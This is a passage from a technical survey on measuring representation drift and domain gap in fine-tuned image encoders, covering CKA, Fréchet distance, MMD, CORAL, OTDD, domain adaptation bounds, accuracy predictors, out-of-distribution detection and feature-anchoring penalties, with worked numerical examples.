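$D$ also ignores direction. A head can add a constant to cancel a shift that all the vectors share, but it cannot cancel equally long moves in random directions, and $D$ is the same in both cases. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a squared distance between the internal steps of a fine-tuned image generator and its frozen original can be large even when the two produce the same distribution of images.

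### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations between inputs instead of the vectors themselves. Let the rows of $X$ be the pretrained features of $n$ inputs and the rows of $Y$ the fine-tuned features of the same inputs, after subtracting the mean of each column. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs, so it records which images the encoder places close together. CKA is the cosine of the angle between $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, with each matrix read as one long vector. It runs from 0 to 1, and a lower value means more drift.

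CKA stays the same when the features are rotated, because rotation leaves all the dot products unchanged, and when every feature is multiplied by the same constant, because this leaves the cosine unchanged. Adding a constant to every vector doesn't affect it either, because centring removes the constant. The two encoders can have different numbers of features, provided they process the same inputs, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes.

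CKA does change when some features are scaled more than others. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons for choosing this property. First, it proves that an index unaffected by any invertible linear map gives the same score to all full-rank features once there are at least as many features as inputs. Second, the relative sizes of features affect learning, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions with the most variance. In the paper's experiments, CKA matched corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points, where earlier indexes failed.

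The same property makes CKA a poor measure of lost information. Suppose four inputs have the features $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Stretching the second feature tenfold lowers CKA to 0.714, and deleting it lowers CKA to 0.707. A linear head can undo the stretch by shrinking one weight, but it cannot recover a deleted feature. If the second feature had started a tenth as large as the first, deleting it would have left CKA above 0.9999, which indicates almost no drift, even though a head that relied on that feature would fail.

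*Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that duplicated and redundant features also change linear CKA, and that a score from a finite sample generally guarantees nothing about inputs outside the sample. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) computes CKA between zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP encoders on ImageNet's test images. A high score on these images would not show how far fine-tuning had moved the features of satellite photographs.

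### Fréchet distance

For domain gap, one can summarise each set of features by its mean and covariance and compare the summaries. With means $m_1, m_2$ and covariance matrices $C_1, C_2$, the squared Fréchet distance is

$$d^2 = \|m_1 - m_2\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

For a standard normal distribution and a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 4, the means contribute $(0-1)^2 = 1$ and the variances contribute $1 + 4 - 2\sqrt{4} = 1$, so $d^2 = 2$. For normal distributions, $d^2$ is also the smallest average squared distance needed to move the points of one distribution so that they form the other. In this example, moving each point $x$ to $2x + 1$ achieves that minimum. Each point moves a distance of $|x + 1|$, and the average of $(x+1)^2$ is 2.

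Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced this measure in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* to judge generated images. They passed real and generated images through Inception, a fixed network trained on ImageNet, and compared the features of its last pooling layer. When they added noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to photographs of faces, the distance rose steadily with the amount of distortion. They assumed normally distributed features for convenience, because the normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given mean and covariance. The distance is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and covariance, even if their shapes differ.

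### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect differences in shape. One picks a function, averages it over each set of features, and takes the difference between the averages. MMD, as Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it, is the largest difference that any function of limited size can produce. A kernel $k(x, y)$, which scores the similarity of two vectors, determines the available functions and their size. The maximum then has a simple form:

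$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x, x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y, y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x, y).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from one domain, and $y$ and $y'$ from the other. $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is large when inputs resemble others from their own domain more than those from the other domain. The kernel is usually Gaussian, $k(x, y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, which makes MMD zero only if the two distributions are identical.

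A fair coin that gives $+1$ or $-1$ and a standard normal distribution both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance between them is 0. Under a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 1$, the average similarity is $\tfrac12(1 + e^{-2}) = 0.5677$ between two draws from the coin, $1/\sqrt3 = 0.5774$ between two draws from the normal, and $e^{-1/4}/\sqrt2 = 0.5507$ between a draw from each. $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is therefore $0.5677 + 0.5774 - 2(0.5507)$, or about 0.044.

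The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the distance at which the kernel treats two vectors as different. With $\sigma = 10$, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ in this example falls to about $7 \times 10^{-9}$, which no realistic sample could distinguish from zero. A very wide kernel compares little more than the means, while a very narrow one makes nearly all vectors equally dissimilar. The median rule sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between all pairs of points in the two sets combined, which is about 1.02 here. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (2017) lists many experiments that use the rule, but it isn't guaranteed to give the best bandwidth for detecting a particular difference. The rule also gives each pair of domains its own $\sigma$, so comparing the gap between America and Africa with the gap between America and Europe requires a single fixed bandwidth for both.

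MMD can also serve as a statistical test. The researcher shuffles the two sets together, splits them at random many times, and checks how often a random split gives an MMD as large as the real one. In *CADet*, Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) applied this test to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, using a fixed self-supervised encoder and cosine similarity as the kernel. With 500 images from each set, the test detected a difference in 99.7% of trials. This shift is one of the two in Kumar and colleagues' comparison that were so small that fine-tuning beat linear probing. With enough data the test will detect very slight differences, so a significant result does not show that the gap is large.

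### CORAL and the proxy A-distance

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares only covariances. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, define it for $d$ features as

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\|C_1 - C_2\|_F^2 .$$

CORAL was designed as a training loss that pulls the features of two domains together. It takes little compute and needs no kernel bandwidth, but it ignores the means. Adding 100 to every feature of the African images would not change it. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges that CORAL may also miss structure beyond the covariance.

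The proxy A-distance replaces the formula with a classifier. One trains the classifier to tell which domain a feature vector came from, measures its error $\epsilon$ on held-out vectors (half from each domain), and computes

$$\hat d_A = 2(1 - 2\epsilon).$$

An error of 50%, no better than guessing, gives a distance of 0, and perfect separation gives 2. The distance also depends on the kind of classifier. In the coin example, the best single threshold classifies every value of 1 or more as a coin toss. Its error is 33%, which gives a distance of 0.68. A classifier that can pick out the exact values $1$ and $-1$ makes no errors, which gives a distance of 2.

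Which of two gaps is larger can depend on the measure. The table shows each measure's value for the two worked examples, using the best possible classifier for the proxy A-distance.

| Measure | Standard normal vs normal with mean 1, variance 4 | Fair ±1 coin vs standard normal |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Fréchet distance | 2 | 0 |
| $\mathrm{MMD}^2$, Gaussian kernel, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.159 | 0.044 |
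| CORAL | 2.25 | 0 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.78 | 2 |

The first three measures give the normal pair the larger gap, while the proxy A-distance gives it to the coin pair, because the proxy A-distance depends on how well a classifier can separate the two sets, not on how far apart they are. If a new scanner slightly changes the colour of every image, the Fréchet distance could be tiny and the proxy A-distance could be 2.

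### Optimal transport dataset distance

None of these measures uses the task's labels. Two regions could have identical features overall while the features indicate the class in one region and not in the other. The optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD), which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi proposed in 2020, includes the labels by representing each class as the distribution of its features. If $\alpha_y$ is the feature distribution of class $y$, the cost of matching an example $(x, y)$ from one dataset with $(x', y')$ from the other is

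$$\|x - x'\|^2 + W_2^2(\alpha_y, \alpha_{y'}),$$

where $W_2^2$ is the smallest average squared distance that points must travel to turn one class distribution into the other. The squared OTDD, as *Generating Synthetic Datasets by Interpolating along Generalized Geodesics* (2023) writes it, is the lowest average cost over all ways of matching the two datasets.

Suppose each dataset has one feature, which is 0 for half the images and 10 for the rest. In the first dataset, every image at 0 shows a hospital and every image at 10 shows a settlement, while in the second the labels are unrelated to the feature. Fréchet distance, MMD and CORAL between the datasets are all zero. Each class in the second dataset is split equally between 0 and 10, so turning a class from the first dataset into one from the second moves half its points by 10. The mean squared distance moved is $\tfrac12 \times 10^2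 = 50$, which is also the squared OTDD.

OTDD does not use the names of the classes, however. If the second dataset were the first with its two labels swapped, each class would match perfectly under the other name and the distance would be 0, yet a head trained on the first dataset would get every image wrong. *Dataset Dynamics via Gradient Flows in Probability Space* (2020) describes the treatment of labels as purely geometric, which is useful for comparing datasets with different label sets. OTDD also needs labels from both domains, and those for the new domain are often missing. It takes a lot of computation too, because it requires solving a transport problem for every pair of classes and another for the whole datasets. Treating each class as normally distributed replaces the class problems with the Fréchet formula, and *Busemann Functions in the Wasserstein Space* (2025) reviews further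 shortcuts.

### Practical traps

Encoders often produce hundreds of features, and small samples then give misleading distances. A covariance matrix for 768 features has 295,296 distinct entries, far more than a few hundred images can determine. The true Fréchet distance between two samples' distributions is zero if both samples come from the same 768-dimensional standard normal distribution. But with 500 draws in each sample, the squared distance between their means is about 3.1 on average, and errors in the covariances increase the estimated Fréchet distance further. Heusel and colleagues used 50,000 generated images for each estimate.

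Small samples inflate linear CKA, which hides drift. For two encoders with unrelated, normally distributed features, the expected score is roughly $p/(p+n)$, where $p$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of inputs. With 768 features, that is 0.88 for 100 images and 0.07 for 10,000. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists an unbiased version among CKA's variants. The proxy A-distance has a similar weakness. A linear classifier on 768 features can perfectly separate almost any 769 points, whatever their domains, so its error has to be measured on held-out data.

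The usual estimate of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ leaves out each point's similarity to itself, which makes it correct on average, but it still fluctuates and can be negative. In the *CADet* experiment, the detection rate dropped from 99.7% with 500 images to 70.2% with 200 and 15.4% with 50. For any of these measures, randomly splitting one domain into two sets of the same size as the real samples shows how large a distance chance alone produces. The inputs should also be independent. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so a thousand frames may carry only as much information as a few dozen independent ones. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026), a robot study, therefore uses only 6 to 12 frames from each run to compute MMD.

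The distance also depends on the layer where it is measured. An early layer may register a change in brightness that later layers remove, so a large gap there may not reach the head. In *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities*, Niv and Rabin (2025) measure MMD at the penultimate layer, just before the head, instead of using the output probabilities, because those tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. They also measure how well the classes separate when ID and OOD features are pooled, since two domains can overlap closely while their classes are mixed together.

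Transformers produce a vector for each token (a patch of an image or a piece of a word), and most studies average these into one vector per input. Averaging can hide change, since the average stays the same if half the tokens move one way and the other half move equally far the opposite way. An object that covers 4 of 196 patches also contributes only 2% of the average, even if the prediction depends on it. Tokens that pad a short text to a fixed length should be excluded from the average. If the head reads a single designated token, the distance should use that token, because drift in the average may be a poor measure of change in the head's input.

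CKA requires row $i$ of both matrices to come from the same input. If one matrix holds American images and the other holds African images, the formula still returns a number, but the number depends on the arbitrary order of the rows.

### Fixed and moving rulers

Distances measured inside an encoder that is still training are not comparable over time. If training halves every feature, the squared Fréchet distance between two domains falls to a quarter and CORAL to a sixteenth, even though the domains are no more alike and a head with doubled weights would make the same predictions. MMD with the median rule does not change in this case, because the bandwidth shrinks with the features, but it can change if training scales features by different amounts.

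This happened in Sun and Saenko's experiment, where they applied CORAL to the outputs of a new final layer. The layer started with very small weights, so the CORAL loss was tiny before the network had learned anything about the task. It later grew to about the size of the classification loss. Most of the early rise could have come from the growing scale of the outputs, so the CORAL curve alone doesn't show that training drove the domains apart. Comparing this network with a second one trained without the CORAL loss is more informative. The second network's distance ended at least 100 times larger, though this ratio also reflects both scale and alignment.

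A frozen encoder always produces the same features for a given image, so a larger distance this month than last month reflects different images or sampling error. But any measure computed from those features misses differences between images that the encoder maps to the same feature vector. In the *CADet* experiment, replacing the self-supervised encoder with a supervised one, while keeping the images and the test the same, cut the detection rate at 200 images from 70.2% to 30.5%.

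A separate frozen encoder also cannot measure the domain gap in the features that a fine-tuned model's head receives. That gap may have grown while the gap in the frozen encoder's features stayed constant. Measuring both gaps helps distinguish a change in the data from a change in the model.

### The domain adaptation bound

Even a perfectly measured domain gap does not determine accuracy. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bound the error of a classifier on a target domain (here, the OOD data) when it has learned from a source domain (the ID data). For a two-class task and any classifier $h$ in a set $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear heads on a given encoder,

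$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \big[\epsilon_S(h') + \epsilon_T(h')\big].$$

The target error $\epsilon_T$ is at most the sum of the source error $\epsilon_S$, a divergence term $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, and the best joint error $\lambda$. Two classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ may disagree more often on one domain than on the other, and the divergence term is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers. The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that a single classifier can achieve on both domains.

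To prove the bound, let $h^\star$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^\star$ is wrong or where the two disagree, so $\epsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\epsilon_T(h^\star)$ plus their rate of disagreement. They disagree on the target at a rate at most half the divergence higher than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^\star)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

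The proxy A-distance resembles this divergence more closely than the other measures, but it can be smaller. For the coin and the normal distribution, the proxy A-distance with a single threshold was 0.68. Two thresholds disagree on the interval between them, and the open interval $(-1, 1)$ contains 68% of the normal distribution and none of the coin's values. The divergence for thresholds is therefore 1.37. Fréchet distance, MMD and CORAL cannot simply replace the divergence in the formula, because the theorem does not cover them.

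A small divergence does not guarantee a low target error, because $\lambda$ may be large. Suppose a feature equals $+1$ for settlements and $-1$ for hospitals in America, and the reverse in Africa, with equal numbers of each. The feature has the same distribution in both regions, so the divergence is zero. The best head for America makes no errors there but is wrong on every African image. Any head that classifies a feature value correctly in one region misclassifies it in the other, so $\lambda = 1$, and the bound correctly allows a target error of 100%.

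An encoder can also reach zero divergence by discarding information. Sun and Saenko point out that a network could map every image to a single point, which makes the CORAL loss zero and classification impossible. They prevent this by training on the source labels at the same time. Their method raised average target accuracy from 70.1% to 72.1% across six shifts between photographs of office objects. But source labels do not control $\lambda$, so training could still align African hospitals with American settlements while keeping both the source error and the divergence low.

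Tian (2024), in the course notes *Lecture 2*, gives a version of the bound whose last term is instead the average disagreement between the two domains' true labelling rules. This term is also 1 in the reversed example. The bound needs some term of this kind because comparing unlabelled features cannot show whether the labels mean the same thing in both domains.

With a frozen encoder and linear heads, the divergence and $\lambda$ are fixed before training, so training the head can reduce only the source error. Fine-tuning can change all three terms. Feature distortion corresponds to a rise in $\lambda$, because after distortion no single head fits both the ID and the OOD features. Kumar and colleagues' theory assumes that one set of features works for both domains, which amounts to assuming that $\lambda$ is small.

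Computing $\lambda$ requires target labels, and anyone with enough of them can measure the target error directly. A large divergence also doesn't prove that a model will fail, because the bound is only an upper limit. For example, if a feature identifies the scanner perfectly but the head gives it no weight, the proxy A-distance is 2 and the target error may still be zero. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether feature distances track accuracy on real shifts.

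## Does feature distance predict failure?

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, tested the common assumption that a larger domain gap means lower accuracy. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and ran it on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs under synthetic corruptions of varying severity. For each corrupted set, they measured the network's accuracy and the distance between the set's features and those of the training images. Two sets had almost the same Fréchet distance, 223.36 and 224.04, but the network's accuracy was 61.06% on the first and 46.99% on the second. Similarly, on two sets with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) values of 87.63 and 88.35, its accuracy was 66.53% and 47.73%.

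These pairs are extreme cases. Across all the corrupted sets, a linear fit on Fréchet distance explained 86% of the variation in this network's error ($R^2 = 0.858$). Distance usually separates mild corruptions from severe ones, but it can't determine the accuracy on a particular set.

Feature distance predicted failure less well for natural shifts. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the average $R^2$ over three networks was 0.549. On Office-31, which contains photographs of office objects, $R^2$ was below 0.15 for every network, but the dataset has only three domains, which leaves few points for fitting the line.

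### Why equal distances have different effects

A linear head chooses class $a$ for features $z$ if the margin $(v_a - v_b)^\top z$ is positive for every other class $b$. If a shift adds $\delta$ to the features, the prediction changes only if $(v_a - v_b)^\top \delta$ is negative enough to cancel the margin for some $b$. A shift that leaves every margin unchanged doesn't change the prediction, however far it moves the features.

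Suppose two equally common classes have features at $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, and the head uses only the sign of the first feature. Adding 10 to the second feature of every image gives a squared Fréchet distance of 100 and leaves accuracy at 100%. Subtracting 3 from the first feature gives a squared distance of only 9, but it moves the whole first class across the decision boundary and cuts accuracy to 50%. Xie and colleagues suggest that they got their results because the head is insensitive to some changes, though they did not measure how far each corruption moved images towards the boundary.

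The argument assumes that the correct labels stay the same. If they reverse, as in the earlier example of settlements and hospitals, a head can fail completely even when the feature distance is zero.

### Class separation

One way to take the head into account is to measure how far apart its predicted classes lie. Xie and colleagues' dispersion score groups the unlabelled images by predicted class and computes

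$$S = \log \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j \|\bar\mu - \mu_j\|^2}{k - 1},$$

where $k$ is the number of classes, $m_j$ and $\mu_j$ are the size and mean of group $j$, and $\bar\mu$ is the mean of all the features. For 50 images with a feature of 2 and 50 with a feature of −2, the score is $\log 400$, or 5.99. If blur pulls the features in to 1 and −1, it falls to 4.61. Moving every image by the same amount in a direction that the head ignores leaves the score unchanged.

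The theoretical motivation is a bound on the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve with the given features. For two classes with frequencies $P_1$ and $P_2$ and a distance $\Delta$ between their features,

$$E_{\text{Bayes}} \le \frac{2P_1P_2}{1 + P_1P_2\Delta}.$$

When the classes are equally common, the bound is 50% at $\Delta = 0$ and 12.5% at $\Delta = 12$. However, the score uses predicted classes instead of the true classes used in the bound.

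On CIFAR-10-C, the dispersion score had an average $R^2$ of 0.972 over three networks, compared with 0.874 for Fréchet distance. On PACS, the figures were 0.855 and 0.549. The tightness of each group had almost no relation to error. Replacing predicted labels with true ones made little difference on corrupted images, but it mattered on images the researchers had altered to cause mistakes. Those alterations moved images into the wrong groups and pushed the groups further apart, so the score rose as accuracy fell.

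### Difference of confidences

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar et al., 2021) used the head's probabilities instead of the features. A classifier's confidence in a prediction is the highest probability it assigns to any class. The difference of confidences (DoC) is the average confidence on ID test data minus the average confidence on the new data.

Average confidence alone usually overstates accuracy. Suppose a model has 76% accuracy and 82% average confidence on ID data, and 62% average confidence on new images. Average confidence alone predicts 62% accuracy on the new images. DoC is the 20-point drop in confidence, and subtracting it from the ID accuracy predicts 56%. This fully corrects for overconfidence only if the model is equally overconfident on both sets, so Guillory and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict the loss of accuracy from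 DoC, using shifted data with known labels.

They fitted this regression, and similar ones for several feature distances, on synthetic corruptions of ImageNet. On other corruptions, DoC and Fréchet distance did equally well, with an average error of 3.9 percentage points. On natural shifts, DoC's error was 5.0 points, compared with 9.2 for average confidence. None of the feature distances beat average confidence, and MMD's error was about 10 points. Assuming no loss of accuracy gave an error of 23 points, and the proxy A-distance did little better. The relation between feature distance and accuracy found on blurred or noisy images did not hold for sketches and other natural shifts.

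DoC has limits too. Its average error was 38.9 points on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. On natural shifts, it did no better than average confidence for a network trained with a combination of two methods for protecting against corruptions.

### Comparing predictors with ODP-Bench

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten predictors of model accuracy on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. None is a plain Fréchet or MMD distance between features, so the benchmark tests the alternatives to feature distance. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues computed the correlation between the models' ranking by predicted score and their ranking by actual accuracy, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. They count a predictor as effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7.

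This is a different task from estimating how one model's accuracy varies between datasets, and a score can work well for one and poorly for the other. For instance, the dispersion score depends on the scale of the features, which varies between architectures.

The table gives results for four of the predictors. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimates accuracy as the proportion of new inputs whose confidence is above a threshold chosen on validation data. Agreement uses how often different models make the same prediction. The last column shows how many of all ten predictors were effective.

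| Dataset | Shift | ATC | DoC | Dispersion | Agreement | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.991 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | Repeated data collection | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.323 | 0.996 | 5 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Time and region | 0.964 | 0.172 | 0.678 | 0.859 | 4 |
| iWildCam (camera traps) | Location | 0.669 | 0.341 | 0.273 | 0.508 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour slides) | Hospital | 0.296 | −0.506 | 0.747 | −0.637 | 2 |
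| CelebA (faces) | Worst subgroup | 0.392 | 0.369 | 0.602 | 0.162 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Worst subgroup | 0.052 | −0.752 | 0.782 | −0.530 | 1 |

Nearly every predictor works on CIFAR-10-C, a type of test earlier studies relied on heavily, but none works on all the natural shifts. A negative correlation can be worse than no prediction, because anyone who used DoC to choose a chest X-ray model for this subgroup would tend to choose a less accurate one.

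The results are especially poor on subpopulation shifts. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the test group is blond men. Most of the blond people in the training set are women, so models learn the spurious correlation between hair colour and sex and confidently classify blond men as not blond. To check whether the poor results came simply from testing one group at a time, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on single categories of PACS, which have no strong spurious correlation. The average correlation for five predictors was between 0.64 and 0.79, which supports their view that the spurious correlation in CelebA causes the poor results.

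Pretraining also affects how predictable a model's accuracy is. On PACS, three of the four best predictors ranked models more accurately when training started from CLIP rather than from an encoder pretrained on class labels. Yu and colleagues suggest that pretraining without class labels makes models less overconfident. Training updated the pretrained weights, so the result may not apply to frozen encoders.

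### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A system often has to decide about one input at a time. In research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the unfamiliar inputs usually belong to classes that were not in the training set. For example, a classifier of animals and vehicles might be given a photograph of a house number, so none of its possible answers would be correct. When a model is moved to a new hospital, however, the classes stay the same and the model may still be right.

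A Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features $z$ lie from the mean $\mu$ of the training features, relative to how much those features normally vary in that direction:

$$s(z) = (z - \mu)^\top (C + \lambda I)^{-1} (z - \mu).$$

Here $C$ is the covariance matrix of the training features, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that makes the inverse stable. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 100 and 1, an input 10 units from the mean along the first has a score of about 1, while an input 10 units from the mean along the second has a score of about 100. The system flags an input if its score exceeds a threshold set on familiar data.

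A nearest-neighbour score instead uses the distance to nearby training features, usually to the $k$th closest. It can disagree with the Mahalanobis score. If half the training images have a feature value of −10 and half have 10, the mean is 0 and the variance is 100. A new image with a value of 0 gets a Mahalanobis score of 0, lower than that of any training image, although its nearest neighbour is 10 units away.

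*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tests how well such scores work on modern frozen encoders. It compares two methods on 59 pairings of an encoder with a detection task (51 with images and 8 with text). One is the Mahalanobis score. The other is ReSCOPED, a small generative model of about 8 million parameters that learns the distribution of the frozen features and measures how typical an input is of its local region. Neither method uses class labels or changes the encoder.

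The table shows the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score with three sizes of DINOv3. AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and its column averages results on two test sets of unfamiliar classes that resemble the familiar ones.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 vs similar classes |
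|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.707 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.797 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.887 |

The smallest encoder is slightly better than the others at distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, because the two look so different. Larger encoders do much better on the two harder tasks. The choice of detector matters less with the large encoder: on ImageNet-200, the Mahalanobis score led ReSCOPED by 0.093 with the small encoder and by 0.005 with the large one. Barkley and colleagues conclude that once the features are good enough, detection depends more on them than on the detector.

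The text results are less uniform. When the task was to detect requests that a virtual assistant does not support, the Mahalanobis score reached 0.791 with BERT, an older language model, and 0.903 with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. When the task was to tell one collection of texts from others, the score reached 0.965 with BERT and 0.951 with Qwen3.

### Does fine-tuning reduce detection?

Fine-tuning on the familiar classes might improve detection, because it separates those classes more clearly. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), using DINOv2 on ImageNet with a nearest-neighbour score. They set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the percentage of unfamiliar images it also accepted, so lower is better.

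| Unfamiliar images | Frozen (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 3.01 | 5.67 |
| Places (scenes) | 42.78 | 43.25 |
| SUN (scenes) | 35.96 | 36.42 |
| Textures | 35.30 | 28.04 |
| Average | 29.27 | 28.34 |

After fine-tuning, detection of unfamiliar images got worse on three of the four datasets, though the change was under half a point on both scene datasets. A gain on textures partly offset the losses, and the average AUROC fell from 92.67% to 92.18%. Accuracy on ImageNet itself rose from 81.7% to 86.0%. Fine-tuning therefore improved classification without consistently improving detection, even though it began with three passes of linear probing, as in LP-FT.

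This is weak evidence that the encoder should stay frozen. Zhao and colleagues then trained separate copies of the encoder's last block for different groups of classes and used a modified method of mixing training images. Together, these changes reduced the average percentage of unfamiliar images accepted to 17.01%. Changing the features can therefore improve detection, but ordinary fine-tuning did not reliably improve it.

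### Where detection on frozen features fails

With the frozen DINOv2 encoder, more than a third of the images were still accepted on three of the four datasets. Zhao and colleagues also found ImageNet categories whose features overlapped, which makes it hard to draw a boundary around them. They suggest that such categories may have been rare in the pretraining data. The results also depend on the encoder. With SigLIP, an image–text encoder, an average of 54.23% of images were accepted, even with the best of four scores.

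Detecting unfamiliar images is also a different task from detecting wrong predictions. On the frozen DINOv2 features, the nearest-neighbour score was better than the head's confidence at detecting new classes. It accepted 29.27% of unfamiliar images, while the head's confidence accepted 40.85%. For detecting wrong predictions, however, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that simple scores based on the head's probabilities did best. It studied classifiers trained or fine-tuned on the task, so the ranking may differ for frozen encoders. Still, a detector chosen to recognise new classes may be a poor choice for finding mistakes on familiar ones.

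Spurious correlations are a particular problem for distance scores. The CelebA training set contains some blond men, so a new photograph of a blond man may have features close to those of training images. If the classifier still mislabels the photograph, a distance score would not flag it.

### What a deployer can infer from an alarm

If the encoder is frozen and the new data is farther from the old data in feature space than random splits of the old data are from each other, the inputs have probably changed in a way that affects its features. That is a good reason to check the equipment, look at the new inputs and label a sample. But accuracy may not have fallen, and it could have fallen even when the distance is small.

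The reliability of an alarm about a single input also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and uses a detector with the average performance of frozen DINOv2. It flags about 71 of the unfamiliar images and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 familiar ones, so about one alarm in eight is correct. This may be acceptable if an alarm sends the image to a person for review, but probably not if the system rejects the image automatically.

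A deployer needs labels from the new data to find out whether accuracy has fallen. The accuracy on 100 randomly chosen inputs has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, about the same as DoC's average error on natural shifts. Unlike DoC, this estimate doesn't require the new shift to resemble earlier ones. A labelled sample from a particular group can also reveal errors that the model makes with high confidence.

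## Penalties that hold features near their pretrained values

A frozen encoder cannot learn distinctions that pretraining missed. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) compared linear probing with full fine-tuning of a CLIP vision transformer on nine image tasks. Fine-tuning was more accurate on all nine. The gain was under 3 points on CIFAR-10 and car models, but 12 points on German traffic signs and 32 on photographs of house numbers, where probing reached only 65.5%. Adapters did little better on house numbers, reaching at most 69.8%. Anchoring features to their pretrained values is meant to achieve most of this gain while limiting the damage to the features.

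### One training step

The usual anchoring loss adds a penalty on model drift to the task loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(g_B(x_i),\, g_{B_0}(x_i)\big).$$

Here $d$ is a distance between the current and pretrained features of the same input, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the task loss. Training uses two encoders, the one being trained and a frozen copy of the pretrained one. At each step, both process the same batch of images. The task loss comes from the head's predictions on the current features, and the penalty comes from the distance between the two sets of features. Gradient descent then updates only the head and the encoder being trained.

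The frozen copy of the pretrained model needs memory for its weights but not for gradients, and it adds one forward pass to each training step. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the extra pass should add about a third to the computation in each step. The increase in training time can be smaller in practice. Huang, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Proxy-FDA*, measured a 7% increase for a penalty of this kind. The finished model runs at its normal speed because it no longer needs the copy. If training doesn't crop or recolour the images at random, one can compute the pretrained features once and store them.

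The two encoders are identical at the first step, so a squared-distance penalty and its gradient are both zero. The penalty takes effect only after the features have moved.

In the earlier example with two inputs, one feature $b$ and a head $v$, fine-tuning raised $b_1$ from 0.707 to 1.132 and ended with overall weights of $(1, 0.62)$ instead of the correct $(1, 1)$. With a squared-distance penalty, the loss becomes

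$$(1 - vb_1)^2 + \lambda(b_1 - 0.707)^2 .$$

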